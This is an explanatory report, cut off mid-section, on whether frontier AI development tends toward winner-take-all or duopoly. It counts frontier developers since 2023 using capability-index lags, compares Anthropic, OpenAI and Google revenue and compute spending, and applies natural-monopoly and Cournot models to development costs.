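# Will frontier AI be winner-take-all, and could only two developers remain in the 2030s?

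## What does "winner-take-all" mean for AI developers?

Frontier AI is the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, compete to set that level, and several Chinese developers follow some months behind. Economists and lawyers disagree about whether several firms can stay in such an expensive contest. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. They expected intense competition only among the models behind the frontier. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, accept that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but argue that training an equally good one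 six months later is cheap, so no leader can keep the market to itself.

This disagreement is partly about what there is to win. Vipra and Korinek mostly ask who can build the best model, while Goldstein and Salib ask what customers could use instead of it.

In a winner-take-all market, a small lead grows until one firm has nearly all of the sales or power. Social networks are the usual example because each new user makes the network more valuable to everyone else, so users tend to gather in one place. Even a leading social network can lose its users to a rival, as MySpace did to Facebook.

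Winner-take-all is also a matter of degree, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies. In its model, developers race for a commercial prize by trying to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. At κ = 0, a head start makes no difference. As κ grows, the model approaches the pure winner-take-all case, in which whoever arrives first wins almost surely. Gan uses κ = 0.075, which was chosen so that the model's developers spend half their computing power on research, and was not measured from any real market. With that value, a developer with two level rivals wins 33 per cent of the time with no lead, 44 per cent with a six-month lead and 55 per cent with a one-year lead. If κ were ten times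 larger, the one-year lead would be practically decisive.

### How developers make and sell a frontier model

Development begins with pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from an immense collection of text, images and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the resources for a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Next comes post-training, much of which is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, often maths problems or programs whose results a computer can check, and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to a correct result. This step matters to the argument over monopoly because, as Goldstein and Salib point out, it depends far more on how many good practice environments engineers can build than on how much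 data users supply.

The final training run accounts for a small part of what developers spend on research computing. They also pay for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only 9.6 per cent going to final runs. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimated shares of 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. If most of the money goes toward finding out what works, competitors who already know can skip much of that spending. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs. Of the two followers, only MiniMax fits this expectation, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

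Running a model for users is called inference. Many customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that the model reads or writes, and individuals can pay a monthly subscription instead. The largest cost is compute, meaning chips, data centres and power. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Inference and research use the same chips, which Gan describes as a budget divided among customers, capability research and safety research. A developer that serves more customers this month has fewer chips for its next model, unless it uses the customers' money to buy more.

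Some developers sell access to a model but keep its trained parameters private, while others publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Either kind can be used for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is cheap, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers doing it with as few as 1,000 examples. Because it requires a stronger model to copy, it cannot by itself advance the frontier.

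### Best model, most revenue, lasting lead

Having the best model, taking most of the revenue and holding a lead that rivals cannot close are different things, and in 2026 some developers have had one without another.

The lead among frontier models changes quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and companies, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9 on release on 5 February 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed it on 19 February with 156.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro retook the lead on 5 March with 157.7. Google's two-week lead did not mean it had won the market, and the margins were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

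A developer's revenue can grow even when it doesn't have the best model. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the same months as a rough patch for the practical quality of its models relative to rivals'. Developers with models close to the frontier can also earn much less than the leaders. China's six leading AI firms build models that trail the frontier by months, but Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that they earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

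A lead that rivals cannot close is harder to observe, because it depends on how the gap will change and not on its current size. A twelve-month gap that shrinks every quarter is less of a barrier than a three-month gap that widens. The lead also need not be in model quality. The essay *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which describes a model of competition between two economies built at the research institute RAND, argues that capabilities may converge while the gaps in deployment and infrastructure keep growing. Suppose two developers release equally good models and split the revenue evenly, but one owns data centres that the other could never afford. They are level on the first two tests, but one of them may already have won on the third.

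### Measuring a lag

The lag is the time a follower takes to match a level of capability the leader has reached. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures it as the time between a model's release and the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, came out 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that level. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag gives no information about how long Z.ai would need to reach that score.

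A follower's lag can be measured in two ways. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if both developers improve at the same speed. For example, if a follower is 10 points behind a leader that gains 20 points a year, the backward-looking gap is six months. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, the forward-looking gap is 12 months.

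In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated both a backward-looking and a forward-looking lag for Kimi-K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. The backward-looking estimate put Kimi-K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. The central forward-looking projection had Moonshot matching Anthropic's Mythos Preview in late December, 8.6 months after Anthropic announced that model in April and a little over five months after Kimi-K3's own release. The backward-looking lag is based on past releases, while the forward-looking lag extends a trend line and has a 90 per cent interval of 7.1 to 10.6 months.

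Even the backward-looking estimate depends on the method. A follower usually falls between two earlier releases. Measuring from the stronger of the two gives the 4.4 months, measuring from the weaker gives 5.3, and fitting a smooth line through all the releases gives 6.1. The choice of test affects the estimate more, as the same model was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 prefers the ECI because it estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, whereas the Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The gap also varies by subject. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average on the ECI since January 2026, but by six to seven months in cyber skills and about seven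 in reasoning about furniture assembly.

### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the standard measure of revenue concentration. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Three firms with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent have an HHI of 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. In this example it is about 2.6.

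If the shares shift to 70, 15 and 15 percent, the HHI rises to 5,350, or about 1.9 effective firms. By this measure, the market is more concentrated than a duopoly of two equal sellers. But three firms are still selling, and their models could be only weeks apart in capability. An effective number near two is therefore not evidence that only two developers remain at the frontier.

### Counting frontier developers

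In this report, a frontier developer is an organisation that trains its own models and whose best model is no more than six months behind the best in the world. A two-developer frontier exists when exactly two independent organisations meet that definition for at least a year. The definition includes companies that use distillation to help train their own models, but excludes those that build products on somebody else's model.

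A worked count for 1 May 2026, using Epoch AI's scores for seven developers, shows how much the details matter. It leaves out xAI, DeepSeek and others, so it illustrates the rule but is not a complete count. The months given for each developer are the time since any of the scored models first reached that developer's current level.

| Developer | Best scored model | ECI | Frontier first at that level | Months behind |
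|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | (leader) | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 19 February 2026 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 19 February 2026 | 2.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 5 February 2026 | 2.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 18 November 2025 | 5.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 150.2 | 18 November 2025 | 5.4 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 7 August 2025 | 8.8 |

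A three-month threshold includes four frontier developers, a six-month threshold includes six, and a twelve-month threshold includes all seven. Four are American at every threshold, so a claim that the American frontier has narrowed to a certain number of developers can be true while the world count is higher.

The last two rows are somewhat unreliable. Alibaba and Z.ai are 0.2 points apart, far inside the margin of error, but their lags differ by more than three months because GPT-5's score of 150.0 falls between them. The count can also change just because time passes. If Moonshot and Alibaba had released nothing stronger by 18 May, both would have been more than six months behind, and the count would have dropped from six to four without any developer failing or merging. This is why the definition requires a full year.

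The count of developers near the frontier also depends on whether it includes unreleased models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, and scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161. If it is included, Anthropic replaces OpenAI as the leader on 1 May. The backward-looking count stays at six, since no other developer's distance from past models has changed by much. The forward-looking count would include at most the four American companies, because even the early ends of scaling01's intervals have Moonshot and Z.ai, the fastest-improving Chinese developers, reaching 161 more than six months after the announcement. Lags also depend on whether they are measured from internal or public dates. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, so using that date would add six weeks to any lag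 measured against the model.

The most workable default is a worldwide, backward-looking count of models that outsiders can test, because anyone can check it and it needs no forecast. Its known bias is that followers look closer to the leaders than they are when the leaders hold back their strongest systems.

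## How many developers are at the frontier in late 2026?

At least three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, met the definition at the start of December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI were level at the top, and Google was a few months behind at most. In August, Meta and SpaceX had been just outside the six-month limit, and several Chinese developers were close to it too. The number of developers at the frontier was one at the end of 2023 and seven in May 2026, and it may have fallen to two for about five weeks that summer.

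### The count since 2023

A developer counts as within six months of the frontier if it is the leader or if its best model beats the best model anyone had released six months earlier. The table applies this rule to past dates using the scores Epoch AI had on 1 September 2026, except in the last row, which uses later and less complete figures. xAI started the Grok models, which SpaceX now makes.

| Date | Best model (ECI) | Score to beat | Frontier developers | Count |
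|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 Dec 2023 | GPT-4 (126.2) | 126.2 | OpenAI | 1 |
| 30 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | 126.2 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 |
| 31 Dec 2024 | o1 (142.7) | 130.0 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Microsoft, xAI | 6 |
| 30 Jun 2025 | o3-pro (147.5) | 142.7 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | 3 |
| 31 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | 147.5 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | 3 |
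| 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | 150.3 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Moonshot, Z.ai | 7 |
| 30 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 155.1 | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| 1 Sep 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 156.2 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Google, Alibaba | 5 |
| 1 Dec 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (about 174) | about 162 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, possibly others | 3 or more |

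In 2023 OpenAI was the only developer at the frontier. GPT-4, released that March, scored 126.2, and the nearest rival at the end of the year, Anthropic's Claude Instant, scored 121.1. GPT-4 kept the top score for about a year. According to Epoch AI, no model since has led for a third as long.

By late 2024 the field looked crowded. Korinek and Vipra had described OpenAI's dominance a year earlier, but their revised paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), reported that 16 AI labs had passed the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The top four labs were close. OpenAI's best model would be expected to win only 57.7 per cent of comparisons with the fourth-ranked model, from Anthropic. xAI had taken third place within 17 months of its founding.

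The figure of 16 counts companies that had passed a fixed bar, GPT-4, which was almost twenty months old on 4 November 2024, the day of Korinek and Vipra's snapshot. The number of companies past any fixed bar keeps rising regardless of what happens at the frontier. To be within six months of the frontier that day, a company had to beat the ECI score of 127.6 that OpenAI had reached in April. Among the companies with a score at that date, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba qualify. Mistral, a French developer, misses by a tenth of a point. xAI would probably also qualify, but its model from that August has no score.

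The moving count swings because the leaders advance in jumps. OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, raised the frontier from 130.0 to 136.6 in September 2024 and to 142.7 in December. At the end of 2024 the score to beat was still 130.0, and six developers beat it, including Microsoft with a small model called Phi-4. Six months later the score to beat was 142.7, and the count fell to three. The count fell again in 2026, after Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had raised the frontier from 150.3 to 155.1 between 18 November and 11 December 2025. On 1 May seven developers were past 150.3, but by 12 June the score to beat was 155.1 and only two were past it.

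The count of seven is one higher than in the worked example for the same day, mostly because that example left out xAI. The counts also differ because Epoch AI calculates all its scores jointly, so new test results shift the scores of old models. In the September version, Z.ai and Alibaba have swapped sides of the line. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune models to the tests and open-weight developers may do so more aggressively, so some of the companies at the lower end of these counts may be further back than they appear.

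Far fewer companies have held first place, only three since GPT-4 came out. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. In nearly half of those changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. On the September scores, 12 of the 17 record-setting models after GPT-4 came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google, and OpenAI led about four-fifths of the time.

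### Five weeks with two developers

In the first half of 2026, people in the industry began to describe the frontier as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. On the September scores, this was true only from 12 June to 16 July. Google dropped out on 12 June because its best model, February's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored slightly below a model OpenAI had released six months earlier, on 11 December. No other developer was closer to the frontier than Google. Moonshot became the third frontier developer on 16 July, when it announced Kimi K3, which was 4.4 months behind.

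Google's exit from the frontier depends on half a point. In the September scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro has 154.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro has 155.1. In a slightly older set, also from Epoch AI, Gemini leads, 155.1 to 154.7. By those scores, Google would have been 4.8 months behind at the end of June, and the count would have been three. Either way, 34 days is far short of the year the definition requires.

July's releases changed how people described the frontier more than they changed the number of developers at it. SpaceX released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 a day later. *The Warring States Period*, an essay for investors published that month, concluded that a perceived duopoly had become a fluid oligopoly, with five credible American companies and ten "at-scale" labs worldwide. Its author had previously expected capital costs to concentrate the returns in a handful of companies,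 but had underestimated how willing investors were to fund challengers.

Being at scale is a lower standard than being at the frontier. Mistral is one of the ten, but its best scored model, from April 2026, matched a level OpenAI had reached 16 months earlier. Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 scored 153.9 and 154.3, each 6.9 months behind at release, so neither company was back inside the limit. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Records 3-Day Slide* reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, conceded that Anthropic's Fable was "definitely better" but said most tasks don't need a model that good. SpaceX charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, against $5 and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which Musk considered comparable. A company can put pressure on the leaders' prices without being at the frontier.

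Google moved in and out of the limit during the year. Between February and October, the new Gemini models that Epoch AI scored were all Flash models, Google's smaller and cheaper line. Gemini 3.7 Flash brought the company back inside the limit on 13 August, but by the same scores it was outside again on 6 September. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google opened to the public on 13 October, scored 166, nine points more than Gemini 3.8 Flash had in early September, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Google gained those nine points in about six weeks, so it was probably never seven months behind in its own labs and had just not released a large model for a while.

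### The American developers in November 2026

Three American companies released new flagship models within ten days in November. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the ECI (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), both with scores of about 174 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*). The November release dates below come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The scores for Google, SpaceX and Meta predate those companies' latest models.

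| Developer | Model | Public release | ECI | Frontier first at that level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | about 174 | 9 Nov 2026 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | about 174 | 9 Nov 2026 | 8 days |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 166 | after 13 Aug 2026 | under 2 months |
| SpaceX | Grok 4.6 | 12 Aug 2026 | 156.2 | 5 Feb 2026 | 6.2 months |
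| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 Aug 2026 | 155.2 | 5 Feb 2026 | 6.0 months |

An eight-day lag is too short to mean anything, particularly because the scores are rounded. The leader also differs by subject. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of OpenAI's current model, took the lead in the autumn, it scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had 167. Models with equal scores can also differ in how pleasant they are to work with. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted.

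Google looks closer on a different test, the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI led the index in January 2026 with Anthropic and Google just behind, a result that The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* treated as a draw. Google then trailed for most of the year. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that on 28 October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and said it ranked first, with a score of 59. Within about two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had taken the lead with 65. OpenAI's new models came second, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Google's next release, Gemini 4 Neon, was a small step up from Carbon. Anthropic's lead depended on running Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, since one setting lower, Mowshowitz notes, "everyone is tied at 62".

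The lags for SpaceX and Meta are much less certain. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 0.1 points more than GPT-5.2 Pro, and a score 0.1 points lower would have made its lag 7.8 months instead of 6.0. Both companies have since released better models, without which they would have been almost ten months behind on 1 December. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, SpaceX's Grok 4.7 passed 5 per cent of attempts and Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 passed 6 per cent. GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8 per cent, Gemini 4 Argon 3.2 per cent and Fable 5.1 9.6 per cent. The margins are small and the test is narrow, so these results don't show that either company has returned to the frontier. To count as a frontier developer on 1 December, each would have needed a model that scored about six ECI points higher than its August one.

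It is also unclear whether SpaceX will keep trying. In late November, Mowshowitz suggested in *AI #196* that it should probably give up and sell its computing capacity instead. SpaceX already rents some capacity to Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in deals that *The Warring States Period* puts at more than $2 billion a month combined.

These lags are all backward-looking, so when the frontier moves fast they make followers look closer than they are. The best score rose by about 11.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 and the November models, compared with Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year since late 2024. Some of that rise is recalculation, since the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 rose by two or three points between Lee's analysis and Mantell and Stewart's newsletter. But Parekh calculates that OpenAI's own published measure of how well its models predict the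 next word of a text, before any training in specific skills, improved about five times as much in 2026 as in the previous three years. Gemini 4 Argon is eight points below the November leaders. Google's backward-looking lag is under four months, but at the old pace of 14 points a year it would need about seven months to gain eight points. Carbon and Neon have probably closed part of that gap.

### Comparing revenue

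The revenue ranking looks clearer than the capability ranking. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI about $10 billion. Pejic (2026) adds in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times as large as Anthropic's.

The two revenue figures aren't quite comparable, because the companies count sales through partners differently. Customers can buy Fable 5.2 directly from Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep part of the payment. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, a developer that counts the full sale reports $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, while one that counts only its own share reports $80 of revenue. Both keep $80, but the first looks 25% larger.

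Anthropic counts partner sales in full and OpenAI's usual figures do not, which overstates Anthropic's lead by an amount that depends on how much OpenAI sells through partners. For illustration, if counting those sales in full raised OpenAI's revenue by 40 per cent, from $10 billion to $14 billion, Anthropic's lead would shrink from about 70 per cent to about 20 per cent. OpenAI would draw level only if the increase were about 70 per cent.

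The gap is much smaller in Parekh's figures from late November, which put Anthropic's annualised revenue (the current rate of sales projected over a year) at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, a difference of 16 per cent. According to Pejic, both companies were growing by roughly 50 per cent a quarter, so growth alone shouldn't have narrowed the gap that quickly. But $70 billion is where Parekh thinks OpenAI's revenue is heading, and the way partner sales are counted may explain some of the rest.

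Google's AI revenue can't be compared directly with OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because Google sells much of its AI through Google Cloud and its office software, Google Workspace, and doesn't separately report what customers pay for Gemini. Even a figure for AI sales in Google's cloud would include sales of Claude, a competitor's product. Meta is also hard to compare because it earns most of its money from advertising, which better models may increase without customers buying them. OpenAI and Anthropic look like a duopoly in revenue partly because they are the only two large American developers that get nearly all their revenue from AI.

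### Which two?

Parekh and Pejic both described the frontier as a race between two developers, but they disagreed about which two. On 26 November, Parekh named Anthropic and OpenAI. The two are tied on the ECI, charge the same list price for their top models and have similar valuations of about $1.2 trillion, with Anthropic somewhat ahead on revenue. On 4 December, Pejic named Anthropic and Google. Pejic argues that access to money decides who can build the best models, that Anthropic's stock market listing gave it a source of funds OpenAI lacks, and that Google can pay for its own development and makes its own chips. Pejic also thinks OpenAI made a mistake by putting consumers before businesses, and Anthropic now has the larger share of business spending.

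Parekh and Pejic are partly answering different questions, since Parekh compares the companies as they stand and Pejic predicts which of them can afford to continue. For November 2026, the evidence on OpenAI favors Parekh's account, because OpenAI's best model was level with the best in the world. But Parekh leaves out Google, which four weeks earlier had announced a model that it said ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index.

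Pejic's prediction relies on the claim that in frontier AI cash often translates directly into model quality, and events in 2026 count against that claim. Google, Meta and SpaceX could all draw on large businesses outside AI, yet all three spent part of the summer more than six months behind two companies that depended on outside investors. Money may matter more over several years than over several months, and if OpenAI ran short, its models would presumably fall behind only after its spending did. But OpenAI would have to stay more than six months behind for a full year before Anthropic and Google counted as a two-developer frontier, and in November it was eight days behind.

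Parekh and Pejic, who both follow the industry closely, include Anthropic in their duopolies but disagree about the second company. Between them they name three companies, the same three that clearly pass the six-month test. Their disagreement suggests that the choice of survivors is still open, but it isn't evidence against one of the three dropping out, which may well happen. Past rankings are a reason for caution about anyone's pick, since Anthropic was fourth in Korinek and Vipra's table in November 2024, one place below xAI.

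## Do rising development costs leave room for only two developers?

If money determines who stays at the frontier, as Pejic argues, the number of frontier developers depends on how many can earn back the cost of a frontier model. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in an early version of *Concentrating Intelligence*, reported that training costs for the most advanced models had grown 3.1-fold a year for 15 years. The most expensive model they knew of, Google's Gemini, had cost an estimated $630 million. Anthropic now spends more than that every week on compute of all kinds.

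The number of firms depends on how much customers spend and how hard the developers compete on price, as well as on development costs.

### The natural-monopoly argument

The formal test for a natural monopoly is whether costs are subadditive, meaning that one firm can produce the total output for less than two firms could, however they divide it. The condition, which Goldstein and Salib take from the economist William Baumol, is C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2), where C is the cost of producing a given quantity and Q1 and Q2 are any two amounts that add up to Q.

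AI models easily meet this condition of subadditive costs. Suppose a model costs F to develop and c to run for each unit of use, and the market uses Q units. One developer serving the whole market spends F + cQ, while two spend 2F + cQ because each has to develop its own model. Two developers therefore spend more in total whenever F is above zero. The same is true of novels and video games, yet plenty of firms sell those. With subadditive costs, a second developer duplicates work, but whether it loses money depends on the prices it can charge.

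Goldstein and Salib illustrate the danger with a factory that could make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If somebody built a second one, competition would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, and neither owner would recover the cost of building their factory. Potential competitors can foresee this, so nobody builds the second factory.

Vipra and Korinek divide a developer's costs into the large fixed cost of developing the model, a further cost for each version tuned to a particular customer, and a low cost of running the model. They find some economies of scope, where one company can build several models for different uses more cheaply than separate companies could. Scarce data, chips and skilled researchers also make entry harder. From these factors, Vipra and Korinek conclude that the market for leading models might settle at one producer or a small number.

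Economies of scope can also keep developers in the market. Google can use one model in its search engine, office software and cloud, and recover the development cost from several businesses. It could stay at the frontier even if selling access to the model were unprofitable.

Legal scholars have made the same argument. Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some machine-learning systems may be natural monopolies, and that policymakers had neglected a long legal tradition of regulating such firms. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman extended the argument to the AI supply chain, describing parts of it as monopolies or oligopolies. At RAND, Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk adapted general criteria for a natural monopoly, including subadditive costs and economies of scale and scope, to the way developers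 produce models. Their *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024) applied these criteria to the market for pre-trained models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

Goldstein and Salib group these works as warnings of monopoly and object that they predate reasoning models and the cheap models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If developers can build a good model cheaply six months after the leaders, the F to use when estimating the number of frontier developers is lower than what the leaders spend, though the leaders' own F is still very large.

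### What the leading developers spend

Anthropic has published the most detail because it had to file a prospectus, called an S-1, before selling shares to the public. The table uses figures from that filing and estimates based on it from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
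| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14 times |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4 times |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9 times |
| Research compute as a share of revenue | 103 per cent | 36 per cent | |

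Anthropic's research compute, including all use by its own staff, grew about fivefold in a year. Its revenue grew much faster, so research went from costing more than the company's revenue to costing about a third of it.

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose further in the third quarter, to nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. It estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion in the coming years, almost all of it on compute. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Two of Anthropic's largest suppliers, Google and SpaceX,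 also compete with it.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. In the third quarter, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Jin, *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*), so its costs were about $21 billion. In 2025, its costs were $34 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

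Google and Meta don't say how much of their computing goes to frontier models, so outsiders estimate how many chips developers use rather than how much they spend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026), it puts Google DeepMind between 1 million and 2.5 million. SpaceX's AI business was probably fifth. Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI, yet it reached the top of the capability rankings in 2026.

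### How many firms can cover their costs

In Cournot competition, a few firms each choose how much to sell, and the price adjusts until customers buy it all. This model fits AI fairly well because developers reserve compute a year or more ahead and can sell only what that compute can serve.

Suppose customers spend a fixed total, S, however much AI they get for it, so the price per unit is S divided by the total quantity sold, Q. Each of n identical firms pays F to develop its model and c to serve each unit.

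1. A firm that sells the quantity q has revenue of Sq/Q and pays cq to serve its customers.
2. One more unit adds S(Q − q)/Q² to its revenue. This is less than the price, because the extra unit also lowers the price of everything else the firm sells. The firm expands until the added revenue equals c.
3. Since the firms are equal, q is Q/n, and the price works out at cn/(n − 1). The gross margin, which is the share of the price left after serving costs, is 1/n.
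4. Each firm has revenue of S/n and keeps 1/n of it, so it earns S/n² before paying F.

Firms keep entering as long as S/n² covers F, so the number of firms is the largest whole number no greater than the square root of S/F. There is room for two firms when F is between one ninth and one quarter of S, only one when F is above a quarter, and at least four when F is below a sixteenth.

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an example whose numbers can be used directly in this formula (Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). A firm spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for training and half for serving customers. The serving half supports $150 billion of revenue, leaving a profit of $50 billion. Amodei stressed that the numbers were stylised and not Anthropic's own.

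Three such firms have a combined revenue (S) of $450 billion. With development costs (F) at $50 billion, S/F is 9 and its square root is 3, so the market can just support three firms. If F rises to $60 billion, S/F falls to 7.5 and its square root to 2.7, which leaves room for only two.

| Cournot market with S = $450 billion | Three firms, F = $50 billion | Three firms, F = $60 billion | Two firms, F = $60 billion |
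|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per firm | $150 billion | $150 billion | $225 billion |
| Left after serving costs | $50 billion | $50 billion | $112.5 billion |
| Profit or loss after F | 0 | −$10 billion | $52.5 billion |

An extra 20 per cent on development is therefore enough to reduce the number of firms the market can support from three to two. The formula doesn't show which firm would leave, or when. Each firm would lose $10 billion a year if all three stayed, but would gain $52.5 billion a year if one of the others left first, so each has a reason to stay for as long as its investors allow. Three developers could remain for years in a market with room for two.

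Amodei's account of profit also means that F isn't fixed. A developer buys its compute before it knows how much customers will want, and whatever they don't use goes to research. In the example, each dollar spent on serving brings in three dollars of revenue. If revenue is only $100 billion, serving takes $33 billion of the compute, research gets $67 billion, and profit is zero. If revenue is $180 billion, research shrinks to $40 billion and profit rises to $80 billion. Research spending is highest when sales disappoint. If all three firms had a $100 billion year at once, S would be $300 billion and F $67 billion, and the market would have room for two firms. A single bad year probably wouldn't drive anyone out, since firms would buy less compute the next time, but firms with long contracts can't cut back quickly.

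### Margins and differentiated models

Amodei also expects a Cournot equilibrium, with "three, maybe four" firms, the number he sees in cloud computing. But his stylised firm keeps two thirds of its revenue after serving costs, while under the formula each of three equal firms would keep one third. Even with two equal firms, each would keep only half.

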